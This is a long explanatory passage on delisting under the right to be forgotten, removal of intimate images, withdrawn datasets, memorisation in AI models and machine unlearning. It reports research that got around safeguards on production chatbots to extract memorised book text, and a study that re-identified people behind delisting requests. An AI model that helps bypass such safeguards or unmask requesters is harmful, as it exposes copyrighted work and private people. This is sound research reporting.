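*The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016) recounts how this right began in Europe. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported the forced sale of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer with social security debts. He paid the debts, but years later a search for his name still led to the article. In 2009 he asked Google to remove the link, and Google refused. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in his favour in May 2014, in the case known as *Google Spain*.

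Under the ruling, people can ask a search engine to drop results for their name that are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". The engine must weigh the request against the public interest, including the person's role in public life. *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* lists some of Google's decisions. The company delisted a 2003 article about a family's living conditions because of its age and the lack of public interest. It refused to delist 11 pages about a politician's allegedly illegal professional practice because the politician still had a public role.

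The right to be forgotten covers only searches for the person's name. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025) gives the example of an article that mentions both John Doe and 10 Eye Street. After Doe's request succeeds, the search engine may still show the article to anyone who searches for the address.

Google and Microsoft both publish figures. The Bing figures, from Microsoft's *“Right to be Forgotten” Requests*, also include requests under a similar Russian law.

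| | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2014 to February 2025 | May 2014 to June 2026 |
| Requests | 1,728,375 | 113,763 |
| Web addresses in those requests | 6,809,234 | 374,766 |
| Share delisted, of addresses decided | 51.3% | 51% |

Google received about 178,000 removal requests in the year to February 2025, compared with about 119,000 in 2019. Approval rates vary widely between countries. In the first half of 2026, Bing accepted 56 per cent of the addresses in British requests but 22 per cent of those in German ones. The figures don't show whether Microsoft judged German requests more strictly or received more weak ones.

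### How far the right extends

In 2015 the French data protection authority, CNIL, told Google to delist results worldwide, and Google appealed, according to Search Engine Land. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice ruled that EU law requires delisting only on the versions of a search engine for EU member states. The engine must also prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching the results through other versions. Under the ruling, national authorities may still order worldwide delisting after weighing privacy against freedom of information. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* the same year, the Court took a similar position on orders for hosts to remove content worldwide.

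Google removes the result from all its European versions and blocks it for anyone who appears to be searching from the requester's country. An employer in Toronto who searches for the woman's name could still find the forum page, and so could someone in Europe who uses a proxy to appear to be elsewhere. Xue and colleagues searched google.com for 80 people whose delisting requests Google had granted in Europe. The delisted article was among the first 20 results for 44 of them, but was not among the first 200 for 26.

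### A separate route for intimate images

Search engines have separate rules for sexual images, and these apply worldwide. Google accepts requests to remove real images from its results even if the person consented to them, as long as nobody has commercialised them. For fake images, the person must be identifiable and must not have agreed to their distribution. Google also accepts requests about pages that associate someone's name with pornography for no apparent reason. It may refuse to remove newsworthy material.

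People list the address of each page on Google's standard removal form, and Google reviews only those addresses. Since February 2026, people have also been able to select several images in the search results and report them together, as Wong explains. Google may limit a removal to searches for the person's name if, for example, the page is also about other people.

Google then tries to find and remove duplicates of the image, unless the person opts out. This could spare people some of the repeated forms that one of Qiwei and colleagues' interviewees had to send, because they would not need to report a copy at a new address if the software recognised the image.

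Google's filter for similar searches goes further than removing duplicates. *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* says that after a successful request about a fake image of a person, Google's systems will try to filter all explicit results from similar searches about that person. Because the filter targets explicit results rather than copies of one image, it could hide a newly generated picture that matches no hash on any list. It might also hide explicit material that the person has chosen to publish, which is a good reason to make the filter optional, as Google does in the new process.

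A search engine can use StopNCII.org's hashes to look for copies of an image before the person in it has found one. Hunt announced in September 2025 that Google would start using the hashes within months (*Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*). Bing started earlier and had acted on 268,899 images by the end of August 2024, according to Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024).

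Far fewer cases reach Microsoft through its reporting form. The company's *Digital Safety Content Report* counts 1,086 requests to remove intimate images in 2025 across Bing, OneDrive, Xbox and other services. Microsoft acted on 723 of them. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one request can cover several images and the 268,899 images may include many copies of the same picture. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that hash matching finds many copies that nobody would have reported.

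Unlike platforms that check uploads, a search engine can also check images from sites that would never agree to use a hash list. Bing already does this for CSAM. In 2025 Microsoft flagged and reported 645,118 pieces of apparent child abuse content through Bing, though that total includes pictures that people uploaded to search with. It found over 99 per cent of the content through PhotoDNA scanning and other proactive measures.

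Search indexes don't include copies in private storage. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*, published in May 2026, extends the use of StopNCII.org's hashes to Xbox, the free version of Teams, and OneDrive, its file storage service. That may catch some of these copies.

### Who can still find the photograph?

Delisting mainly affects people who did not already know about the photograph. Sophie Mortimer, manager of the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, told SWGfL that people are devastated by the fear that family, friends and colleagues will see their images, and called search engines the gateway to those images.

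The trade publication PPC Land reports that Google's 2024 changes reduced exposure to explicit image results by over 70 per cent. That figure covers only Google's results and does not measure how many people still reached the images another way.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people a month visit the forum page: 300 from Google searches for the woman's name, 100 from other Google searches and 600 from links on forums and in chats. Removing the page from searches for her name would leave 700 visitors a month, and removing it from all Google searches would leave 600. Delisting can therefore work very well for someone whose photograph people find mostly by name, but it can make little difference to someone whose photograph circulates in a closed community.

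Delisting may also slow reposting. In the earlier model, each visible copy led to three attempts to repost it. With 60 per cent of attempts going to services that check uploads, each copy led to 1.38 more. If delisting reduced reposting attempts by 30 per cent, from 3 to 2.1, each copy would lead to

2.1 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.97

further copies, and the chain would slowly die out. The real effect is probably smaller, because the people most likely to repost the photograph already have the link or a copy.

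The woman can check the results by searching for her own name, though she would need to try several search engines and, for a European delisting, search from several locations. Bing requires a separate removal request, so a clean result in Google doesn't mean that Bing's results are clean too.

### Can outsiders identify delisted pages?

When Google delists a page under the European right to be forgotten, it tells the site's owner the page's address but not who asked for the delisting. The BBC, the *Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Guardian* published lists of their delisted pages, citing transparency. Xue and colleagues studied 283 of these pages and identified who had made the request for 103 of them.

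Google hid each page only in searches for the requester's name. The page still appeared in other searches, and most articles named only a few people, so researchers could identify a requester by searching for each name in the article. This failed in 180 cases, probably because the requester's name was not in the article.

The researchers also tested whether they could find delisted pages that weren't on any newspaper's list. Among 4,164 articles in the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo*, they found two, along with the names of the people who had requested the delistings. Extrapolating from the British sample, they conjectured that the method could uncover 30 to 40 per cent of delisted news pages across the EU. They expected delisted pages to be much harder to find on social media, where there are only a few among billions of others.

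If Google hid a page from all searches, comparing results would no longer reveal the requester's name. Xue and colleagues note that many people would regard hiding news articles this way as censorship. Hiding an intimate photograph from all searches is easier to justify, and Google's full removal already does this. A partial removal hides the page only from searches for the name of the woman pictured, so someone might still be able to identify her by comparing results.

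### Do AI assistants honour delisting?

People increasingly ask an AI assistant about someone instead of reading search results. There seems to be no published audit of whether assistants leave out delisted pages. Whether they do probably depends on where they get their information.

An AI tool that relies on a search engine may never retrieve a page that the engine has removed from all results. Peec AI, a company that tracks how often AI tools cite websites, found that ChatGPT and two of Google's AI search features cited the online encyclopedia Grokipedia less often while the site was losing visibility in Google in early 2026. This is only weak evidence about pages delisted for one person's name, because it comes from a single website that had dropped in the rankings.

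Delisting by name could fail even if the assistant uses the same search engine. If a user asks about the woman, the assistant may split the question into several searches, one of which contains her employer and home town but not her name. The engine may return the delisted page for that search because the delisting covers only searches that include her name. The assistant could then connect the page to her in its answer.

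Some assistants may also collect pages themselves. Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools and found that some retrieved information from publishers that had blocked their crawlers. The test did not involve delisted pages, but it suggests that instructions meant to limit access do not always work.

An assistant may also answer without searching, using what its model learned in training, and a model has no index entry to delete. Developers can filter out answers that contain a particular person's name. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes simple filters that match the exact full name and more sophisticated ones that recognise other ways of referring to the person. Both leave the information in the model.

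An auditor could test assistants using the names of consenting volunteers whose delisting requests succeed. The auditor would ask each assistant the same questions before and after delisting, with web search on and off, and record whether the page or its contents appeared. Turning search off would help distinguish what the assistant found by searching from what its model learned in training.

### Public access, publicity and removal records

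Delisting makes lawful pages harder to find. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* identifies several interests at stake: the publisher wants to reach readers, searchers have a right to receive information, and the list of results may be a form of expression by the search engine.

Supporters of the European right can reply that the page stays online and that other searches still lead to it. Search engines also refuse to delist almost half of the addresses they review. But Search Engine Land reported that the 1,000 most frequent requesters accounted for 20.8 per cent of Google's delistings, and that most were law firms and reputation management agencies. Such firms may represent many private individuals, so the figure does not prove abuse, but it suggests that the right is easier to use for people who can pay for help.

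False copyright complaints are a more serious threat to public access. Southern (2026) warns in *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google* that a complaint can remove a live page from Google's results before anyone resolves the dispute. European privacy requests carry less of this risk because Google reviews them manually before acting. For intimate images, the argument for removing first and restoring later applies equally to search engines and platforms.

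A request can also draw attention to what someone wants to hide, which is known as the Streisand effect. Costeja González won his case, and thousands of websites now mention his name. Xue and colleagues looked for this effect among the 80 people they had identified, comparing the two months before and after newspapers republished the delisted links. Google had enough search data for 22 people, of whom 10 attracted more searches afterwards and 12 fewer. On Twitter, 20 people received more mentions and 24 fewer.

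Xue and colleagues found no general Streisand effect, although a few people attracted much more attention afterwards. The newspapers had published links without naming the people who had asked for the delisting. The researchers think the effect might have been much stronger if the newspapers had published the names.

Public archives of removal notices, such as Lumen, create a similar risk. A copyright notice can contain the address of the page someone wants to hide, so an unedited copy may help people find it. But without a public record, journalists and researchers would find it harder to detect false complaints or excessive removals by a company. An archive could publish the website, the date and the type of request while giving full addresses only to vetted researchers. For intimate images, even the website's name may reveal too much if the site is small and easy to search.

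## What stays in datasets and models after the source is deleted?

Developers collect much of the training data for AI models from the public web. If a crawler visited the forum while the woman's photograph was there, the photograph may now be in a dataset, and a model may have been trained on it. Deleting the forum page does not remove the photograph from the dataset or undo the training.

### From a web page to a trained model

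A crawler saves the forum page's text and the addresses of its pictures. Somebody building a dataset then selects pictures from the crawl, usually ones with captions. The finished dataset may contain the pictures themselves or only their addresses and captions. Researchers and companies download it, and some publish smaller or edited versions. A developer trains a model on one of these copies, and other people may adapt that model.

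| What somebody deletes | What this prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph on the forum | New crawls of the photograph; new downloads from its address | Copies that crawlers and dataset users have already saved |
| Its entry in the crawl | New datasets built from the corrected crawl | Datasets that people have already built |
| Its entry in the official dataset | Training on later downloads of the dataset | Earlier downloads and edited versions |
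| One company's copy of the dataset | Further training on that copy | Other people's copies; models the company has already trained |
| The developer's trained model | Further use of the developer's copy | Weights that others have downloaded or adapted |

Deleting a photograph at its source works better when the dataset lists only the web addresses of images, because anyone who uses the list afterwards will find nothing at that address, even if their copy of the list is years old. Deletion does not affect a dataset that contains the images themselves.

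### Withdrawn datasets stay in use

In 2014 eight surveillance cameras on the campus of Duke University recorded people who had not consented to appear in a dataset. The dataset, DukeMTMC, was freely available to researchers in the United States, Europe and China. Its creators took it down on 2 June 2019, after critical research and a report in the *Financial Times*. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) notes that people could still download the dataset and edited versions of it the following year, and that scientific publications still used them.

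Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of photographs of well-known people, also remained available after its withdrawal. People continued to download it from Academic Torrents, according to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020). Torrent users download pieces of a file from each other's computers, so no single host can remove all the copies.

In 2021, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied both datasets and a third withdrawn collection, Tiny Images. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarises their finding that DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were still widely available on file-sharing sites and in edited versions. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) adds that published papers used the withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in the months after their withdrawal. Some of these papers probably describe work that began before the withdrawal, but that would not explain the new downloads.

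It is unclear how quickly such use declines. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, while an earlier study had found 21. The two studies may have searched differently, and neither could count projects with private code.

Edited versions of a dataset are harder to trace than plain copies. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes how developers added masks to the faces in withdrawn datasets during the pandemic to improve facial recognition. Edited versions also tend to lose the original's documentation and warnings, so a researcher who downloads one under a new name may not know that it contains pictures from a withdrawn dataset. The exact hashes of the edited pictures will not match those of the originals.

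Licences give a dataset's creators little control over it after release. *Multimodal datasets* recommends a more restrictive licence for one large image collection, to limit its use outside research. But *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* cites MegaFace, a collection of face photographs that companies obtained even though licences prohibited commercial use of 69 per cent of the images. The dataset's creators had no ready way to enforce the restriction.

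Some researchers doubt that withdrawing a whole dataset is the right response. *Multimodal datasets* calls it "often a step backwards" because it does little about the underlying problems, and *Automating Ambiguity* asks whether only those who can afford it will still have access to image datasets. An alternative is to remove only the harmful part. The researchers behind ImageNet, another large image collection, found potentially offensive labels in 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people and planned to remove them.

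These objections are weaker for intimate images, because a dataset's creators can remove one photograph without closing the whole collection. But they first have to find it, and people who have already downloaded the dataset have to remove it from their own copies.

### The LAION-5B case

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion image addresses and captions that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. *Multimodal datasets* had criticised how LAION released and distributed a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the addresses in LAION-5B led to suspected CSAM. LAION took the list offline, then published a cleaned version in August 2024.

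By then, developers had trained models on the original list, including versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The cleaned list helps developers who train new models on it, but it does not change existing models or copies of the old list. A conscientious holder of an old copy could compare the two lists and delete the entries LAION removed, along with any pictures already downloaded from them. LAION cannot make holders do this, and it has no complete record of who they are.

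### What can people extract from a model?

Whether a trained model still contains a particular picture depends on whether the model memorised it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce particular training data in its output. Memorisation also includes data that someone could reconstruct by examining the model in other ways. Successful extraction therefore proves memorisation, but a failed attempt does not rule it out.

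In the best-known experiment on images, from 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the most duplicated images in an image generator's training data and found near copies of 109, or about one in 3,200, as Mai and colleagues report. The rate for pictures that appeared only once was probably much lower, but the experiment could detect only copies that its method got the generator to produce. A model may also memorise just part of a picture, which is harder to detect, according to research reviewed in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026).

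More recent and detailed evidence comes from books. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 language models whose weights anyone can download. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is

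p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given everything before it. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, p would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, and somebody would need about 200 attempts on average to get the exact passage.

The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in 1,000 attempts. Exact continuations of unfamiliar text are far less likely than that. The researchers also tested a novel published after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in it reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

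At least by this test, most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but some had memorised large parts of certain books. The following table gives the share of two books' text in passages that the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
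| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Meta trained both models on a collection that included both books. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, and the model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book in one continuous piece. The copy scored 0.992 on a measure of word-for-word similarity where 1 is a perfect match. Their method involves no randomness, so repeating it with the same settings should produce the same text.

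These results also show that an average reveals little about any one work or person. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from the collection of nearly 200,000 books. If the books were equally long, that average would be the same whether the model had memorised 0.6 per cent of every book or all of 1,200 books and nothing of the rest. The woman could not tell from a developer's low average for images whether her photograph was one of the exceptions.

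### Do safeguards keep memorised material in?

Companies that offer models through an app or website can train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filter their output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each system a short opening passage from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two systems complied directly, but the researchers first had to get around the safeguards on the other two. They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

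| System | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards first? | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each system, so the table does not rank the systems by safety. They also chose mostly books they expected the models to have memorised, but most experiments still recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

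GPT-4.1's figure of 4 per cent may understate how much of the book it had memorised, because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again from the opening of each later chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text from some books.

The percentages for books do not apply to photographs. A language model continues a text from its own earlier words, so getting one passage right helps it produce the next, whereas an image generator usually starts from a short description. Nobody seems to have published an equally detailed study of individual pictures in current image models.

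### What makes memorisation more likely?

Duplication is one of the best-established causes of memorisation. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing famous quotations that appear on many websites. Another model, Phi 4, could reproduce a few passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates even though its developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The passages were quotations from other sources, including the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

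Removing one source from the training data may therefore achieve little if the same material appears elsewhere. Suppose a dataset includes ten copies of the woman's photograph, each from a different website. Deleting the copy from the original forum leaves nine. A developer can remove duplicates before training, but only those the software recognises.

Larger models generally memorise more. Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninth as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised much less of the books that Cooper and colleagues compared. Among models of similar size, newer Llama models had typically memorised more than older ones, and models from other companies had memorised far less of some books than Llama models. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to developers' training choices, including whether they remove duplicates.

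People who already know part of the original can also extract more. With prompts of 50 tokens, the researchers could extract about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and with prompts of 800 tokens, nearly 80 per cent. Mai and colleagues point out that methods for extracting pictures likewise require known prompts or substantial knowledge of the training data. This offers some protection against strangers who don't know what to look for, but less against the former partner, who may know the caption the photograph appeared under. He has little need to extract it from a model, though, because he already has the photograph.

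Small fine-tuning sets carry a different risk because training repeats each example many times. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which is how people make LoRAs. If somebody trains a LoRA on 20 photographs of the woman for 2,000 steps, using one photograph per step, the software processes each photograph 100 times, much as if it appeared 100 times in a larger dataset. Memorisation in LoRAs also increases with their rank, a setting that determines how many numbers the add-on file contains, according to research cited in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*.

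The one-in-3,200 result therefore offers little reassurance about LoRAs. Mai and colleagues note that most research on memorisation has examined language models and general image models rather than LoRAs. They cite one study that partially reconstructed training images of a person from a LoRA's weights alone. They also report that tests for whether a particular image was used to train a model work better on small models that have learned their examples too closely, and that LoRAs for NCII and CSAM are often of this kind.

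### Is the model itself a copy?

If the law treats a model as containing a copy of a work, everyone who downloads the model's weights may be receiving another copy. The opposing German and English rulings mentioned earlier came within a week of each other in November 2025.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the Munich Regional Court's central finding: "The song lyrics at issue are reproducibly fixed in the models." The court did not think it needed to establish in detail how memorisation works. According to the headnotes of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), comparing the original with the answer to a simple prompt can prove memorisation. A memorised work counts as a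 reproduction because it has a physical form in the model and people can perceive it indirectly through the output.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, in London. The High Court judge described the model's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", as quoted by IRIS Merlin, the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal database.

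The two rulings conflict less than these statements suggest, because the claimants argued different things. GEMA showed that the system output the lyrics. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" because making its weights would have infringed copyright if the training had taken place in Britain. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty did not claim the model stored its photographs. The London court therefore did not have to decide what follows if somebody can extract a photograph almost unchanged.

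Two other findings in the London judgment could matter a great deal on appeal. The judge found that Stability AI had imported the model into the UK by making its weights available for download there, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. She also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, the company would have known or had reason to know it. Getty's copyright claim failed mainly because she did not consider the model an infringing copy.

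Both cases are under appeal. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Getty received permission to appeal the same month and argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy of the work, as Tobitt (2025) reports. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

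In July 2026 the Munich court extended its reasoning from lyrics to music when it ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, in a case about six compositions. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail but still contains a recognisable work, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The comparison fits a memorised song better than the whole model, because a JPEG stores one chosen picture, while a model may retain very few of its training examples. The order, LG München I (2026), prohibits Suno from reproducing the works in Germany by storing them as model parameters, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

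US courts have so far focused on whether companies may train models on copyrighted works and on what the models produce. Cooper and colleagues think that a model could count as a copy of the books it has memorised, though not of every book in its training data. A court could then order the destruction of copies of the model, as courts have done with pirated DVDs. If people had downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, which the researchers consider a conservative assumption, each download could count as distributing a copy of *Harry Potter*. They see it as a drawback that the law would then be harsher on developers who share their weights than on those who keep their models private, even if the private models have memorised just as much.

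A copy can remain in a model even after a court rules that the model contains it. The Munich court accepted that developers cannot easily remove data from a trained model but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that companies may need filters, licences or retraining. Filters would not change the weights, and retraining would affect only future versions of the model.

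### Privacy and criminal law

If the woman's former partner took the photograph, copyright law may not help her, but data protection law does not depend on who took it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant, considering all the means they are reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to assess this case by case. They can order a developer that used personal data unlawfully to correct the problem and, in serious cases, to erase the model.

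The Munich court asked whether particular lyrics were in the model, whereas the Board's test concerns how likely extraction is. A developer could therefore fail the Board's test even if nobody had yet extracted anything. It could also pass even if its model had memorised a few pictures, provided that recovering them took unrealistic effort. The book experiments suggest that regulators should be cautious about accepting a low average extraction rate as proof that extraction is unlikely.

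In criminal law, guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image, so that offenders cannot avoid the law by keeping abuse material in a zip file. Mai and colleagues ask whether model weights could count as convertible data too. A zip file preserves its pictures exactly, but weights reflect patterns across the whole training set, and most training images probably cannot be recovered from them. The researchers conclude that the answer depends on whether someone can recover a specific image, and consider it unclear whether memorisation alone would be enough.

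If a widely used image generator had memorised one abuse image, a broad interpretation could mean that everyone who had downloaded the weights possessed illegal material without knowing it, although many laws also require some knowledge or intent. A narrow interpretation could let someone keep a LoRA that reliably reproduces an abuse image and argue that it is only a file of numbers. A test based on how easily someone can recover the image would distinguish these cases better than a single rule for all models. It would also resemble the practical test that Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to adopt.

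Such a test is hard to apply to intimate images, because the obvious way to find out whether a model can reproduce the woman's photograph is to prompt it to do so. Mai and colleagues warn that sampling from a suspected NCII model may create new intimate images of the person it depicts. For CSAM, running the test could itself be a crime. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorise organisations to run such tests, but the scheme was not yet operating when Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026. US federal law has no equivalent.

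## Can a trained model be made to forget?

Suppose the woman learns that a company trained its image generator on her photograph, and she asks the company to remove the photo. Deleting the file from the dataset would not change the existing model, so the company could try machine unlearning. The term covers methods with quite different aims, and a company can achieve one aim without the others.

### Three aims with one name

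| Aim | What the woman would gain | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a record's influence | The model is like one trained without her photograph | The ability to produce something similar from other data |
| Remove a capability or concept | The model no longer knows how to make sexual images of her | Traces of the photograph; users who supply what the model lacks |
| Prevent an output | The company's service does not show such images | The photograph's influence and the capability itself |

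A model may still be able to produce an image of something after pictures of it are removed from the training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed Disney images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs in which he appears, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Similarly, a model retrained without the woman's photograph might still produce a sexual image of her by combining ordinary pictures of her with what it learned from pictures of other people.

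Private facts can resurface in a similar way. If a company retrains a model without one patient's records, the model may still predict her illness when a user enters her age and address, because its training data includes records of similar patients.

Blocking an output doesn't remove the data either. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise Spider-Man, so the system still holds information about him even if the model doesn't. To block images of the woman, a company might have to keep a hash of her photograph or a reference picture of her face.

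Removing a capability can fail because users can put the missing information into their prompts. Even if an image generator had never learned what the woman looks like, a user could give it an ordinary photograph of her and ask it to alter the picture.

Which aim matters most depends on the complaint. If the woman objects to the company using her photograph without permission, retraining the model without the photograph may be enough, but a filter does not help. If she fears that strangers will generate sexual images of her, retraining without one photograph may help very little.

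The company also has to decide how much to remove. It could delete only the reported photograph, every picture of the woman, or even group photographs with her in the background. Related material stays in the model if the company removes too little, but removing too much can damage unrelated abilities in ways that are hard to predict.

### Retraining all or part of a model

The surest way to remove a photograph's influence from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" and judge cheaper methods against it. Retraining is extremely expensive for large models, and impossible if the developer no longer has the original data.

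Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a cheaper exact method in *Machine Unlearning*. They call it SISA training, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. A developer has to adopt it before training begins:

1. The developer randomly divides the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard, without passing any information between the models.
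3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the model's weights before each new slice.
4. When someone uses the system, the software combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote.

If the woman asks for her photograph to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contains it, starting from the last weights saved before that model trained on the slice containing the photograph. The developer must also delete the old weights saved after that slice, because the photograph influenced them.

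Suppose a developer has a million records in 20 shards. Each shard holds 50,000 records, so one deletion requires retraining on about 50,000 records instead of a million. But if 20 people ask for deletions at once, their records will probably be spread over many shards. The chance that a particular shard contains none of the 20 records is (19/20)²⁰, or about 36 per cent. On average, the number of shards that need retraining is therefore

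20 × (1 − (19/20)²⁰) ≈ 12.8

The same calculation gives the following averages for other numbers of requests, before any saving from slices.

| Deletions handled together | Shards affected | Records used in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 226,000 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 401,000 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 641,000 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 954,000 |

Most of the saving in computation disappears once deletions reach about three times the number of shards. Bourtoule and colleagues also found this in their experiments. If the developer handled 20 requests one at a time, it would process about a million records in total, as many as in one full retraining. Waiting to handle them together takes less computation but leaves the earlier requests unanswered for longer.

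Duplicates make the problem worse. If the dataset contains ten copies of the woman's photograph from different websites, her request alone affects about eight shards.

Slices save less than shards. For a single deletion, they reduce the remaining work by at most a third on average, because when the record is in an early slice, the developer has to repeat nearly everything that followed.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard. On a set of shopping records, it handled eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 categories of pictures, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. Top-five accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label was among the system's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points because each model had learned from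 far fewer examples. When the researchers adapted a model already trained on public pictures to a smaller task, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point with ten shards, but they could delete only the data used for the adaptation.

SISA is hard to use for image generators and chatbots. Classifiers' labels can be combined by vote, but there is no equally simple way to combine 20 different pictures into one. Bogen and colleagues add that developers can't apply such methods to a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way, and that the methods are very expensive for large generative models.

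### What does a certificate of unlearning guarantee?

Certified methods alter an existing model and provide a mathematical limit on how easily anyone could distinguish the result from a model that never used the deleted data. Training involves chance, so the limit compares the probabilities of ending up with different models:

Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ T] + δ

Here U is the model after unlearning, R is a reference model that never used the photograph, and T is any set of possible models, such as all those that pass a particular test. The numbers ε and δ set how large the difference may be. If both are zero, the two procedures produce every possible model with the same probability.

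For example, if ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and the reference procedure produces a model that passes some test 10 per cent of the time, the unlearning procedure must produce one that passes between about 3.7 and 27.2 per cent of the time, so an outsider could learn only a little from the test.

Until recently, most certified methods worked only for simple models or needed mathematical properties that modern neural networks lack. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, by Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), avoids most of these restrictions. The method first limits the overall size of the model's weights. It then trains the model further on only the retained data, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise at every step. The limit on the weights caps how far apart a model trained with the photograph and one trained without it can start, and the noise makes them harder to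 tell apart with each step. Once the model meets the chosen values of ε and δ, ordinary training on the retained data restores its accuracy.

The guarantee compares the result with the output of the same noisy procedure on a model that never used the photograph, rather than with an ordinarily retrained model. The two comparisons are equally useful for privacy because neither reference model depends on the photograph.

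The researchers deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and measured how many passes through the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Noisy training with limited updates | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 passes | 4 passes | 33% |
| 40% | 18 passes | 10 passes | 44% |
| 50% | 30 passes | 23 passes | 23% |

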